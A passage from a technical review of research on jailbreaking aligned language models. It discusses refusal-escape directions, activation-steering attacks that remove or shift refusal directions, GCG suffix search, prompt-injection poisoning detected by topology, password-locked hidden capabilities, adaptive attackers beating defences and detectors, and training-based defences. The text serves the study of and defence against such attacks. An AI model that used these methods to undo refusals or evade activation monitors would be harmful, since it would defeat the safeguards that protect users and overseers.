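Even 100 million is far too small for a well-aligned model. A point drawn uniformly from this simplex gives the harmful replies a total probability of about 901/10,001, or 9%. Because the simplex has so many dimensions, the total almost never differs from 9% by more than one percentage point. So $\gamma=1$ describes models that answer a direct harmful request about 9% of the time.

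The proof measures distance by adding up the changes in all the probabilities. A step of 0.05 can therefore move 2.5 percentage points from safe replies to harmful ones, enough to take a model from 9% past the 10% threshold. A model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time would only reach 3.5%. The formula is consistent with this, because an even spread almost never produces a share as low as 1%, so $\gamma$ would be greater than $10^{500}$ if training always brought the share down to 1% or less.

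A smaller threshold makes the attacker's task easier, but it also makes the result depend less on the geometry. If a 1% share counts as a jailbreak and rewording can always add one percentage point, every model is vulnerable by assumption, whatever the number of dimensions. The theorem assumes a value for $\epsilon$ and does not address how large it is for a real model, which is the important question. It also assumes that the attacker can move toward the harmful zone. The theorem does not rule out a model that responds only to the concept and ignores the wording, which would have $\epsilon=0$.

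The result also depends on how distance is measured. Su and colleagues allow several distance measures and use the most restrictive one in their proof so that it covers them all. If we used ordinary straight-line distance instead, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 10,001 replies could go from 9% harmful to 100% with a step of 0.03, while a model that put nearly all its probability on a single refusal would need a step of about 0.05 to move five percentage points.

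The theorem also assumes that alignment training leaves the harmful replies possible, however unlikely. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers obtained varied harmful replies from aligned models just by changing how the models sample their words. They also offer a theoretical argument that a pretrained model imitates the harmful text in its training data. Its average error on harmful prompts is at most

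$$\frac{\text{training error}+\varrho}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training prompts that are harmful and $\varrho$ allows for the difference between training and new prompts. They quote an estimate that 0.2% of the documents used to pretrain Llama 2 were harmful. By their formula, $\varrho$ is about 0.007 for a model with a million parameters trained on ten billion different prompts. Dividing by 0.002 gives 3.5, but the error can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty. Su and colleagues consider 0.2% a serious underestimate, and a share above 0.7% would rescue the bound for a model that small. For now, the experiments support the assumption better than the theory does.

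Su and colleagues conclude that training should enlarge the safe zone, which is the idea behind their method, E-DPO. The theorem has no direct implications for curved features, because the simplex is flat, a flat plane separates its two zones, and the proof does not depend on how the model encodes harmfulness.

### Refusal-escape directions

A language model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, start with the input instead and treat a whole prompt as one point $X$ in the space of all its embeddings. They allow small changes to $X$ in any direction, including changes that don't correspond to swapping one token for another.

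The theory assumes that the model's reading of a request as harmful depends, to first order, only on changes within some subspace $U(X)$. Small changes perpendicular to $U(X)$ therefore preserve the harmful meaning. The subspace may differ from one input to the next, so the theory permits a nonlinear encoding of harm.

Let $Y$ be a direction in a late layer that separates answering from refusing, and let $J(X)$ be the matrix of derivatives of that layer with respect to the input. Then $J(X)^{\top}Y$ is the change to the input that most efficiently moves the model towards answering. The refusal-escape direction is the part of it that preserves the harmful meaning:

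$$R_Y(X)=P_{U(X)^{\perp}}\!\left(J(X)^{\top}Y\right),$$

where $P_{U(X)^{\perp}}$ is the projection onto the directions perpendicular to $U(X)$. In two dimensions, suppose that harmful meaning depends only on the first coordinate and that $J(X)^{\top}Y=(3,4)$. The refusal-escape direction is then $(0,4)$, and a short step of length $s$ along it moves the model towards answering by about $4s$ without changing the meaning. If $J(X)^{\top}Y$ lay entirely within $U(X)$, the refusal-escape direction would be zero, and refusal would depend locally only on how harmful the model takes the request to be.

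A refusal-escape direction doesn't require curvature, since one can exist even if the subspace $U(X)$ is the same everywhere. If $U(X)$ does turn as the input changes, an attacker who keeps moving in a straight line eventually starts to change the request's meaning and has to bend the path to preserve it. A direction that works on one request may also change the meaning of another. This fits the hypothesis that nonlinear encodings hinder universal attacks, though escape directions still exist at each input.

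### Tracing the directions through the layers

Chen and colleagues also break the refusal-escape direction into contributions from different parts of the network. They carry the harmful-meaning subspace forward from layer to layer, with $U_{t+1}=J_tU_t$, where $J_t$ contains the derivatives of layer $t$. They carry the answering direction backward, with $G_t=J_t^{\top}G_{t+1}$, starting from $Y$ at the end. At each layer, they split $G_t$ into a part $A_t$ inside $U_t$ and a part $R_t$ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts satisfy

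$$R_t=P_{U_t^{\perp}}\!\left(J_t^{\top}A_{t+1}\right)+J_t^{\top}R_{t+1}.$$

The first term, leakage, arises when the model's internal measure of harm influences refusal in a later layer, but changes that leave the measure itself the same can still alter that influence before it reaches the later layer. A layer that stretches some directions of its input more than others generally causes leakage, while one that only rotated its input would cause none.

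Applying the formula repeatedly, from the input to the final layer, gives the sum of all the leakage plus a final term, the terminal source, which is the part of $Y$ that lies outside the harmful-meaning subspace at the end of the network. Chen and colleagues then group the leakage by the component that produces it: normalisation, attention, the feed-forward blocks, and the residual connections that add a block's input to its output.

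The decomposition is exact for any choice of $U(X)$ and $Y$. For example, the contributions would still add up if $U(X)$ were a subspace that encodes the language of the prompt. Researchers can use the identity to locate escape directions in a network, but not to confirm that the chosen subspace represents harm.

### A trade-off for perfect safety

Chen and colleagues next ask whether a network could remove these directions for all the harmful inputs in some region. They assume that the relevant quantities are real-analytic, as polynomials are, so their values on any small open region determine their values throughout the surrounding connected region. If the contribution from normalisation, residual connections or the terminal source is zero throughout the harmful region, it must therefore be zero throughout the larger one. Otherwise, every input in the larger region has others arbitrarily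 close to it where the contribution is nonzero.

They argue that the attention and feed-forward blocks would have to cancel these contributions while also producing good answers to harmless requests. By their theorem, no single setting of the weights can do both exactly if the two tasks require different functions, because a network that matches the cancelling function on the harmful region must also match it on the harmless region.

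The theorem's conclusion depends on suppression being exact. The function $1/(1+e^{-50x})$ is real-analytic and never reaches zero, but it is below $10^{-21}$ wherever $x\le-1$ and within $10^{-21}$ of 1 wherever $x\ge1$. A network could likewise make its escape directions negligible near harmful requests and still behave differently near harmless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they don't prove that the two functions differ in any particular model. The theorem is a reason to doubt perfect fixes, but it doesn't establish what a good but imperfect fix would sacrifice.

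### One fixed direction per prompt pair

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used five aligned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and five published attack methods. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They matched the two prompts token by token, filled the gaps with vectors of zeros, and moved from one to the other in a straight line through embedding space.

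For each pair, they calculated the direction that most affects refusal at the original harmful prompt and used it to represent harmful meaning along the whole path, rather than estimating a subspace that varies with the input. They describe this as a controlled reference choice and not the only way to apply the theory. Because the direction is fixed, the experiments can't test whether the encoding of harm turns or bends.

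The first finding is that adding empty token positions to a harmful prompt exposes a refusal-escape direction. Before padding, this direction is zero by construction, because the direction used to represent harm is also the one that most affects refusal. The harm direction is zero at all the added positions, so any sensitivity there automatically counts as a means of escape. The result shows that the model responds to what occupies the new positions, as expected, but not that it responds for reasons unrelated to harm.

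Chen and colleagues also measured the share of local movement towards answering that ran along the refusal-escape direction, and it was consistently close to 100%. But three of the five attack methods keep the original prompt intact and add text around it. If the matching procedure lines up the whole original prompt, the prompt's tokens don't move along the path, and all the change happens at positions where the harm direction is zero. The share must then be exactly 100%, whatever the model does. The other two methods rewrite the request, so their results are more informative.

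The terminal source made the most consistently positive of the separate contributions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a side-channel that affects refusal without going through the model's representation of harm. A poorly chosen harm direction could produce the same pattern, since a single line captures little of most other directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Part of the evidence doesn't depend on the harm direction. Many models stopped refusing well before the end of the path, often in the first 5% for the two Qwen3 models and typically between 20% and 60% for the Llama and Gemma models. A weakened version of the added text was therefore often enough to stop a refusal. But the intermediate points are mixtures of embeddings that no one could type, and a guard model counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing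 successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and with harmless rewrites, which would show whether any of these patterns is specific to jailbreaks.

### How much text an activation can control

An older line of work gives the attacker direct access to activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, studied models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He used optimisation to search for a vector that, when added to the activations of the first few tokens, would make the model produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens.

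The longest sequence that the attacker could force with a 50% success rate grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled, and roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions of the activation space. In the Pythia family, each forced token required about 15 to 24 activation dimensions, although the largest model had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Phi-1, from another family, required 48. When one vector had to work on several texts, each with its own target, the achievable length fell in proportion to the number of texts.

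Fort explains the pattern by comparing the dimensions of the attacker's input with those of the desired output. Some of the pattern follows from counting. An attacker who chooses among $2^b$ inputs can't select among more than $2^b$ outputs, so the length of the forced text can't grow faster than in proportion to the number of bits the attacker controls. The experiments show how close the models came to this limit, with the attacker needing between 15 and 49 bits of control for each bit of output.

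Replacing tokens gave far less control than editing activations. In the smallest Pythia model, forcing one output token required replacing about eight input tokens, but editing only a twenty-fourth of one token's activations. Editing activations was about 200 times as powerful per token, while the difference in the number of bits predicts a factor of about 500. Fort regards this as good agreement for such a simple theory. The token search was greedy, handling one position at a time, so a more thorough search could only have made token attacks look stronger and the agreement worse.

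Fort put no limit on the size of the added vector, so the experiments measure control rather than the smallest successful change. They therefore don't show how close a model is to giving a forbidden answer. A jailbreak is also less demanding, because the attacker will usually accept any of a huge number of harmful replies rather than one exact string. Dimension again explains the results without reference to the curvature of individual features.

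*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) later measured how quickly the success rate of token attacks on Pythia models rises as the attacker uses more computing power. The rise was generally slower for larger models on most of the classification tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, but faster on a task about comparing word lengths. This is compatible with Fort's result that larger models offer more control through each token's activations, because the amount of control possible doesn't determine how much computing power an attacker needs to find it.

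### Discrete prompts

The most obvious difference between text and images is that a token cannot be changed by a small amount. This is not the main obstacle to carrying the theorems over, because concentration of measure also occurs in discrete spaces. For example, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent random choices, implies that if half of all 1,000-token strings have some property, then at least 99% of all such strings either have it or can be given it by replacing at most 67 tokens.

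But nearly all strings of 1,000 tokens are gibberish. Real prompts are a tiny fraction of them, just as photographs are a tiny fraction of all pixel grids, so a theorem about typical strings may not apply to real prompts. Changing 67 of the 1,000 tokens can also turn a request into a completely different one.

Defining a distance between prompts is a harder problem. Su and colleagues point out that any change to a prompt is noticeable, unlike a faint change to an image, so it is difficult to say what a bounded attacker may do. A suitable distance would have to put all rewordings of a harmful request close together and requests with different aims far apart. Counting edits does neither, because many edits can leave the meaning unchanged, as NIST's example of the drawn word showed, while replacing the single word "cause" with "prevent" reverses the request.

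Defences with mathematical guarantees run into this problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines two that check altered copies of a prompt. One guarantee holds only if the attack depends on a suffix that stops working after a limited number of character edits, and the other only if the adversarial text is a single stretch of limited length at the end of the prompt. If an attack doesn't meet the condition, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the outcome depends on how the underlying model behaves. An attack that rephrases the whole request may not meet either condition.

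### Activations between the prompts

Whether theories about activations carry over to jailbreaks depends on how close prompts can bring a model's activations to those where an attack works. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues rules out only exact matches, so it doesn't settle whether prompts can get close enough.

In $d$ dimensions, it takes at least $2^d$ points to come within half a ball's radius of every point in the ball. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and about 17 bits per token, so by this rough count, there are too few prompts shorter than about 240 tokens for their activations to come that close everywhere. Longer prompts are numerous enough, but their activations need not be spread evenly, and it would be surprising if they were.

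Searches so far suggest that large gaps remain, though no search can try every long prompt. Besides their token-by-token search, Mishra and colleagues tried automated prompt optimisation and other methods, and none reproduced the steered activations. Their results also held in a model whose weights were rounded to four bits.

These gaps give ordinary models little protection. The simple text-based attack that worked on the ordinary Llama 3 8B succeeded in 77% to nearly 100% of cases across six ordinary models, compared with 98% to 100% for steering. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase, which is a crude measure because the same models avoided those phrases 4% to 56% of the time without any attack. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report vulnerability to prompts separately from vulnerability to edited activations.

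Robustness results from continuous theory carry over to prompts more readily than vulnerability results do. If no change of length up to $r$ in the activations of a refused request can end the refusal, then no prompt that produces activations within that distance can end it either, though prompts that produce activations farther away still might. A change that does end the refusal doesn't show that some prompt can, because it may lead to activations that no prompt comes close to producing.

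The two kinds of theory are closer for models that accept images. Fort notes that some of these models encode an image as activations and insert them between the activations of the text. An attacker who supplies the image can then make small, nearly continuous changes to the input, much as in the original research on adversarial examples. The image encoder still limits which activations are possible, but the attacker does not have to choose from a fixed vocabulary.

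## In experiments, does nonlinear encoding help or hinder attackers?

The experiments so far don't settle the question. When researchers weakened the linear encoding of safety in three chat models, attacks along one fixed direction usually became much less effective. But in the one model where they tried a text-based attack, that attack worked at least as well as before. Another group edited the activations of five models and found that edits guided by nonlinear patterns were more effective than linear ones at both stopping and causing refusals. Neither group changed a safety feature's curvature while keeping everything else the same.

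### Does width give attackers a straighter target?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue that linear structure makes models vulnerable and that this structure emerges as models get larger. In their account, an abstract concept such as safety gets a clear direction of its own only once the activation space has enough dimensions. Making a model wider would therefore also give attackers a direction to push activations along.

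They tested the link between width and linear structure with emotion instead of safety, because many small models have no safety-trained version. The models read short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events, such as a friend failing to turn up. In plots of the first two principal components at the last layer, the two groups formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in smaller ones. Linear probes tested on emotions absent from their training data were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones.

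However, the wider models also had more parameters and came from several families, so width may not be the cause. The comparison doesn't show that wider models are easier to attack. After a shift along one direction, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model still refused 11% of harmful requests, while the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model refused 1%.

Teo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions with weights of length at most $L$, on $N$ normally distributed activations with $D$ dimensions, it is at most about

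$$L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}.$$

Halving the number of dimensions lowers this bound by 29%. They infer that a concept with a single direction in the larger space will spread over several in the smaller one, and that an effective direction will therefore be harder to find. This doesn't follow, because the bound concerns random labels. A yes-or-no concept needs only one dimension, and a narrow model can still reserve one for it. Narrower spaces also force features to overlap more, and in toy networks that overlap made attacks easier.

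### Projecting to fewer dimensions

Teo and colleagues tried two ways of reducing dimensions, each combined with further safety training. The first applies a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, to the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. In Llama2-7B-Chat, it shrinks these vectors from 128 to 64 dimensions in one of the 32 heads in each layer. The second, a bottleneck, compresses the whole activation after the first layer from 4,096 to 2,048 dimensions, then expands it again.

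They then attacked the models by shifting activations along the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, the same kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues used. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

| Condition | Llama2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 97% | 92% | 99% |
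| Original model, attacked | 3% | 41% | 11% |
| Random projection, attacked | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Same training without the projection, attacked | 66% | 37% | 14% |
| Bottleneck, attacked | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| Same training without the bottleneck, attacked | 55% | 0% | 8% |

The random projection protected all three models, and the bottleneck protected two of them. Safety training alone explains part of the gain in Llama but little or none of it in the other two. When the attack removed the direction instead of shifting along it, the models with the random projection again refused at least 96% of requests, while those with the bottleneck refused between 65% and 97%.

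The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because neither method permanently narrows the activation space that the attacker edits. The random projection acts only inside attention heads, and the layers after the bottleneck can write to all 4,096 dimensions again. The position of the projection also affected refusal, even when its size stayed the same. When Teo and colleagues moved the random projection to other heads in Llama, refusal under attack ranged from 55% to 94%, and for two of the eight heads they tried, refusal was lower than with safety training alone. Moving the bottleneck from the first layer to the last reduced refusal from 95% to 45%.

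A usable direction also survived in the defended models. Teo and colleagues pushed activations the other way, towards refusal, while the models read harmless requests:

| Model | Version | Harmless requests refused, no push | Harmless requests refused, pushed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Original | 0% | 100% |
| | Random projection | 28% | 63% |
| | Bottleneck | 0% | 30% |
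| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Original | 0% | 62% |
| | Random projection | 25% | 55% |
| | Bottleneck | 7% | 41% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Original | 1% | 91% |
| | Random projection | 12% | 76% |
| | Bottleneck | 3% | 74% |

A single direction could therefore still cause many refusals in every defended model, even in those where it could no longer stop them. The table also shows that the random projection made the models refuse 12% to 28% of harmless requests without any attack.

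The projection damaged other abilities too. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 24.3% to 1.9% and Qwen's from 82.0% to 27.7%. The bottleneck did much less damage to Llama and Gemma. But it reduced Qwen's score to 27.8%, and Qwen was also the model it protected least.

Teo and colleagues suggest that the defended models may encode safety nonlinearly. In plots of the first two principal components, harmful and harmless prompts were more mixed than in the original models. This is weak evidence, because the two groups also looked mixed in the original Gemma until a third component separated them. Linear probes on the full activations, which are better evidence, lost accuracy in the defended versions of Llama and Gemma but only slightly in those of Qwen, even though the random projection had raised Qwen's refusal rate under attack from 11% to 89%. Resistance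 to the attack therefore doesn't closely follow how linear the encoding is.

### A weak line can be enough

An appendix to the same paper covers Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which separates harmful and harmless prompts less cleanly than the larger models do. The shift along one direction still reduced its refusals to 1%, lower than in any of the three larger models. If linear structure were the weakness, this less linear model should have been harder to attack that way. With the random projection, it refused 54% of harmful requests under attack, though the standard deviation between runs was 22 percentage points. With the bottleneck, it refused 11%, fewer than the 19% with safety training alone.

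An attacker can exploit a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly, because the attack only has to move the harmful prompts far enough, not classify each one correctly. Suppose the positions of harmful and harmless prompts along some direction form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the model refuses everything on the harmful side of the midpoint. The best linear probe along that direction is right only 69% of the time. But if the attacker pushes every harmful prompt three standard deviations towards the harmless side, the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse rises from 31% to 99%.

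The other appendix test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for text that makes a model comply. Teo and colleagues treat it as a nonlinear attack because it doesn't explicitly target a direction. GCG succeeded in 42% of cases against the original Llama2-7B-Chat, 43% against the bottleneck version and 53% against the version with the random projection. If these figures come from 100 requests each, as in the main experiments, the 11-point increase could be due to chance. Even so, there is no sign that weakening the linear encoding helped against this attack.

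### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, present evidence that nonlinear features are part of how jailbreaks work. They applied 35 published jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which may include the 300 unaltered requests, since 35 × 300 is 10,500. They ran these on five open models: Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The median method succeeded between 2% and 10% of the time against four of the models and 26% of the time against Ministral, which has had no explicit safety training. The best method succeeded 14% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B and more than 90% of the time against Ministral.

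They then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using only the prompt's activations before the model began its reply. One kind of probe was linear, another was a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer of eight ReLU units, and a third was a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. The training and test sets contained equal numbers of successes and failures. On methods in the training data, accuracy was over 80% for the two Llama models and Ministral and at least 70% for the other two.

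The linear probes were only modestly less accurate than the nonlinear ones, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence for a nonlinear encoding. The clearest advantage of the small nonlinear probes was that they transferred better to layers they hadn't been trained on.

When Kirch and colleagues left one jailbreak method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Results were consistently better for Ministral. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different nonlinear features and that no simple universal feature explains jailbreaks.

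The probes may instead have learned to recognise the methods. Suppose the data for Llama-3.1-8B contained only two methods in equal numbers, one with the highest recorded success rate (40%) and one with the median rate (4%). In a balanced set of successes and failures, a rule that predicts success for the first method and failure for the second would be right 76% of the time. This rule uses no information about why an attempt worked, and it would be useless for a new method. A fairer test would compare successes and failures of the same method.

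Jailbreak methods may end refusal in the same way even when transfer between them is poor. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six jailbreak methods all tended to weaken the same refusal direction. Different kinds of prompt may therefore leave distinct traces in the activations and still affect refusal through a shared direction.

### Nonlinear edits, for attack and defence

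Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide edits to the models' activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. They limited the edits to strengths that left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, nearly unchanged. Edits guided by the small nonlinear probes raised the attack success rate the most, to nearly double the rate without edits. Edits in the opposite direction reduced harmful answers with all three kinds of probe. The small nonlinear probes again worked best, and did better than one round of ordinary safety training on the same data.

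The researchers take this as evidence that features linked to jailbreak success are nonlinear and affect behaviour. But the comparison changed several things at once. Each linear edit shifted every activation by the same amount in the same direction. The nonlinear edits took repeated steps and adjusted them to each activation, so they could make larger changes where necessary. The researchers also tried 24 settings for each nonlinear edit but only five for each linear one.

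Some of these factors could be separated using a simple control: a linear edit whose size is adjusted for each activation. Only the size can be adjusted because a linear probe gives the same direction everywhere. If this edit closed most of the gap with the nonlinear one, the advantage would come mostly from choosing the right size, not from any nonlinear feature.

The edits guided by transformer probes were also nonlinear, repeated and tailored, yet they worked less well than those guided by the small nonlinear probes. These properties are therefore not enough to make an edit effective, and the quality of the individual probe matters too.

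Even if the nonlinearity was responsible for the benefit, the encoding need not be curved. Each of the small probe's eight hidden units responds to one fixed direction, so every edit the probe guides combines the same eight directions, in proportions that change only when a unit switches on or off. The edits therefore stay within a flat eight-dimensional subspace. Their success is equally consistent with a cone of refusal directions, a separate direction for each cluster of prompts, or a curved encoding.

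The result is also hard to apply to model design because the same kind of probe was best for both attack and defence. Kirch and colleagues compared tools on five models without changing how the models encode harm. Their result suggests that a more detailed map of the activations helps both attackers and defenders, but it doesn't show whether a model with a more curved encoding would be safer.

### The shape of poisoned activations

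A different kind of evidence comes from topology, which studies properties such as how many separate pieces or loops a shape has. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) used persistent homology, which finds such features in a set of points at every scale.

The method joins every pair of points closer together than some distance $\epsilon$ and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined. As $\epsilon$ grows, separate pieces merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the distances at which each loop appears and disappears. Points spread evenly around a circle, for example, produce one loop that appears early and lasts until $\epsilon$ is large enough for triangles to fill the circle.

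Fay and colleagues applied this to six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared ordinary prompts with poisoned ones, in which a retrieved document contained hidden instructions. Each sample consisted of 4,096 activations from one layer. The poisoned samples were generally more spread out and had fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, for instance, samples from ordinary prompts had about 155 more loops on average than poisoned samples.

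The pattern had exceptions. At the last layer of the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, the poisoned samples had more loops, and in Llama 3 70B, whether they had more or fewer varied by layer. Fay and colleagues also trained two models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3 8B, the results with the capability hidden mostly resembled those for the poisoned samples. In the deeper layers of Mistral 7B, the loops appeared at larger distances when the password was present, the opposite of the expected pattern.

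Loops don't measure curvature. Random points in a flat space also produce many small loops by chance. If every activation were twice as far from the centre, all loops would appear at twice the distance and last twice as long, although the shape would be the same. Only the number of loops would stay the same, and that was the least consistent part of the pattern.

A logistic regression on the topological measurements separated poisoned samples from ordinary ones perfectly. But each sample contained thousands of activations, and in Mistral 7B a standard linear classifier was already at least 99.5% accurate on single activations at every layer tested. A flat boundary therefore easily separates the two kinds of activation, and Fay and colleagues present topology as a complement to linear methods that describes how the activations differ.

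The changes in shape also don't distinguish successful attacks from some of the failed ones. Fay and colleagues measured how much neighbouring activations vary outside their main direction of variation. In the middle layers, this spread was higher than normal both when the model carried out the hidden instructions and when it ignored them. It was low when the model explicitly refused.

Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, some of them designed to evade a detector that reads activations. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the attack samples had 4 loops and the ordinary ones had 12. The attack samples also started with fewer separate pieces (50 versus 64), which would by itself reduce the number of loops. The pattern may well survive attempts to evade that detector, but nobody in the competition was trying to evade a test based on loops.

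### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Resistance to linear attacks gives limited protection because an attacker can choose another kind. Security depends on the best attack available to a given attacker. The random projection in Llama offered no protection against someone who can only write prompts, since the success rate of the text-based attack rose from 42% to 53%. Someone who can also edit activations lost one very effective option but could still use the text-based attack.

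An adaptive attacker also looks for new attacks of the kind the defence was meant to stop. Teo and colleagues don't report attacks that use several directions or a different direction for each request. The nonlinear edits of Kirch and colleagues would be an obvious test for the projected models, because these edits don't require a linear encoding. A defence may also hide a weakness without removing it. If harmful requests lie on opposite sides of a circle, for instance, the usual method finds no direction, but a small change to each request's activations still ends the refusal.

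*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using human and automated attackers that could adapt to each defence. The attackers broke all 12, either fully or substantially.

*The Attacker Moves Second* also argues that the usual tests of such defences are too weak. Researchers often reuse a fixed collection of known jailbreak prompts, which worked on some earlier model but were not designed to defeat the new defence. A low success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of safety.

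Monitoring many dimensions doesn't solve the problem either. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attackers bypassed detectors that read thousands of activation dimensions.

Spreading refusal over several directions is not enough either. Coalson and Hong found that current models use several features for refusal but that suppressing one is often enough to end it. Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that a refusal decision can be spread over many directions and still fail in one early stretch of the response.

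### The experiment that is still missing

Teo and colleagues changed the models but mostly used one kind of attack, while Kirch and colleagues varied the edits but left the models as they were. To find out what curvature does, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment.

Researchers would need groups of models with the same architecture, width and training data that differ only in how strongly the encoding of harmfulness bends. A toy network would be the easiest place to start, because they could fix the encoding to an arc of any radius. In a language model, they would have to confirm that the bend is real, for instance by using requests on a single topic that range from mild to severe.

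The models should also refuse equally often without an attack, answer harmless requests equally well and use the same number of dimensions for harmfulness. Otherwise a difference in vulnerability could come from over-refusal, lost ability or the number of dimensions. Another group of models should receive the same amount of extra training without a change in curvature, since safety training alone raised Llama's refusal rate under attack from 3% to 66%.

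Every model would then face the same set of attacks with equal computing budgets. The results would distinguish three possible effects of curvature:

| Attack | Curvature opens shortcuts | Curvature removes shared directions | Curvature only hides the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared push, calculated from averages | No firm prediction | Less effective | Less effective |
| One shared push, found by a thorough search | No firm prediction | Less effective | Equally effective |
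| A push tailored to each request | A shorter push is enough | No change | No change |

More than one of these effects could occur together. Prompt-based attacks would need a separate comparison, because prompts may not reach such a shortcut.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between 42% and 53%, researchers would need about 320 requests per model. They would also need several training runs for each level of curvature, because identical training can produce quite different results. In the Llama experiments, the refusal rate under attack after safety training alone had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs.

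## Can training reshape the geometry so that models resist attack?

Training can make a model considerably harder to attack, and several methods do so by changing how refusal is laid out in activation space. Some spread refusal over more directions. Others line up two directions, or reduce how far a jailbreak moves the activations. None of them changes curvature alone, so they don't fill the gap left by the earlier experiments. Their side effects range from losing a fraction of a point on a knowledge test to making the model refuse everything.

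### Spreading refusal over more directions

Removing one direction is enough to stop many models from refusing. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this weakness to the way refusals begin. Training data for refusal often repeat the same first words, such as "I'm sorry". To make a word $r$ more likely as the first word of a reply, training pushes the final activation in the direction

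$$w_r-\sum_k p_k\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the output direction of word $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives it. If every refusal starts with the same word, every push contains the same term $w_r$, and the pushes end up nearly parallel.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For each harmful prompt, he takes the activation and subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts, then stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $M$, then $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length of the rows along the $i$-th principal direction, and

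$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 3 if they spread equally over three perpendicular directions. The strongest direction accounts for $1/\mathrm{sr}(M)$ of the total, so removing it erases 80% of the total when the stable rank is 1.25 but only a third when it is 3. For OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3 on several sets of harmful prompts.

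The same formula applies to the first words of the refusals. Each refusal in the training data can be written as a table row with a 1 in the column for its first word and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of that table is one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. If all 40 refusals start with the same word, the stable rank is 1. If they use 16 different first words as evenly as possible, the most common one occurs three times and the stable rank is 40/3, or about 13.3.

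Labunets tested whether varied openings protect a model by training OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings led to a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and removing the difference between the averages stopped fewer refusals. He also followed two versions throughout training, and the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, the difference is only seven questions.

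The attacker in these tests calculated the direction from the same prompts that the attack then used, which favours the attack. But the attacker didn't adapt to the defence by removing several directions, which is the obvious response when refusal is spread over several. Labunets left that out of the study. He also doesn't report how much varied openings reduce the model's usefulness.

The defence changes rank, which is different from curvature. Measured from the centre, points spaced evenly around a circle and points that evenly fill a flat disc both have a stable rank of 2. Labunets notes that stable rank doesn't measure the local dimension of a nonlinear manifold.

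### Training with the refusal direction removed

Another approach is to remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) call their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and, like Coalson and Hong, found that very different jailbreaks all tend to weaken the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along that direction to the average value for the original harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

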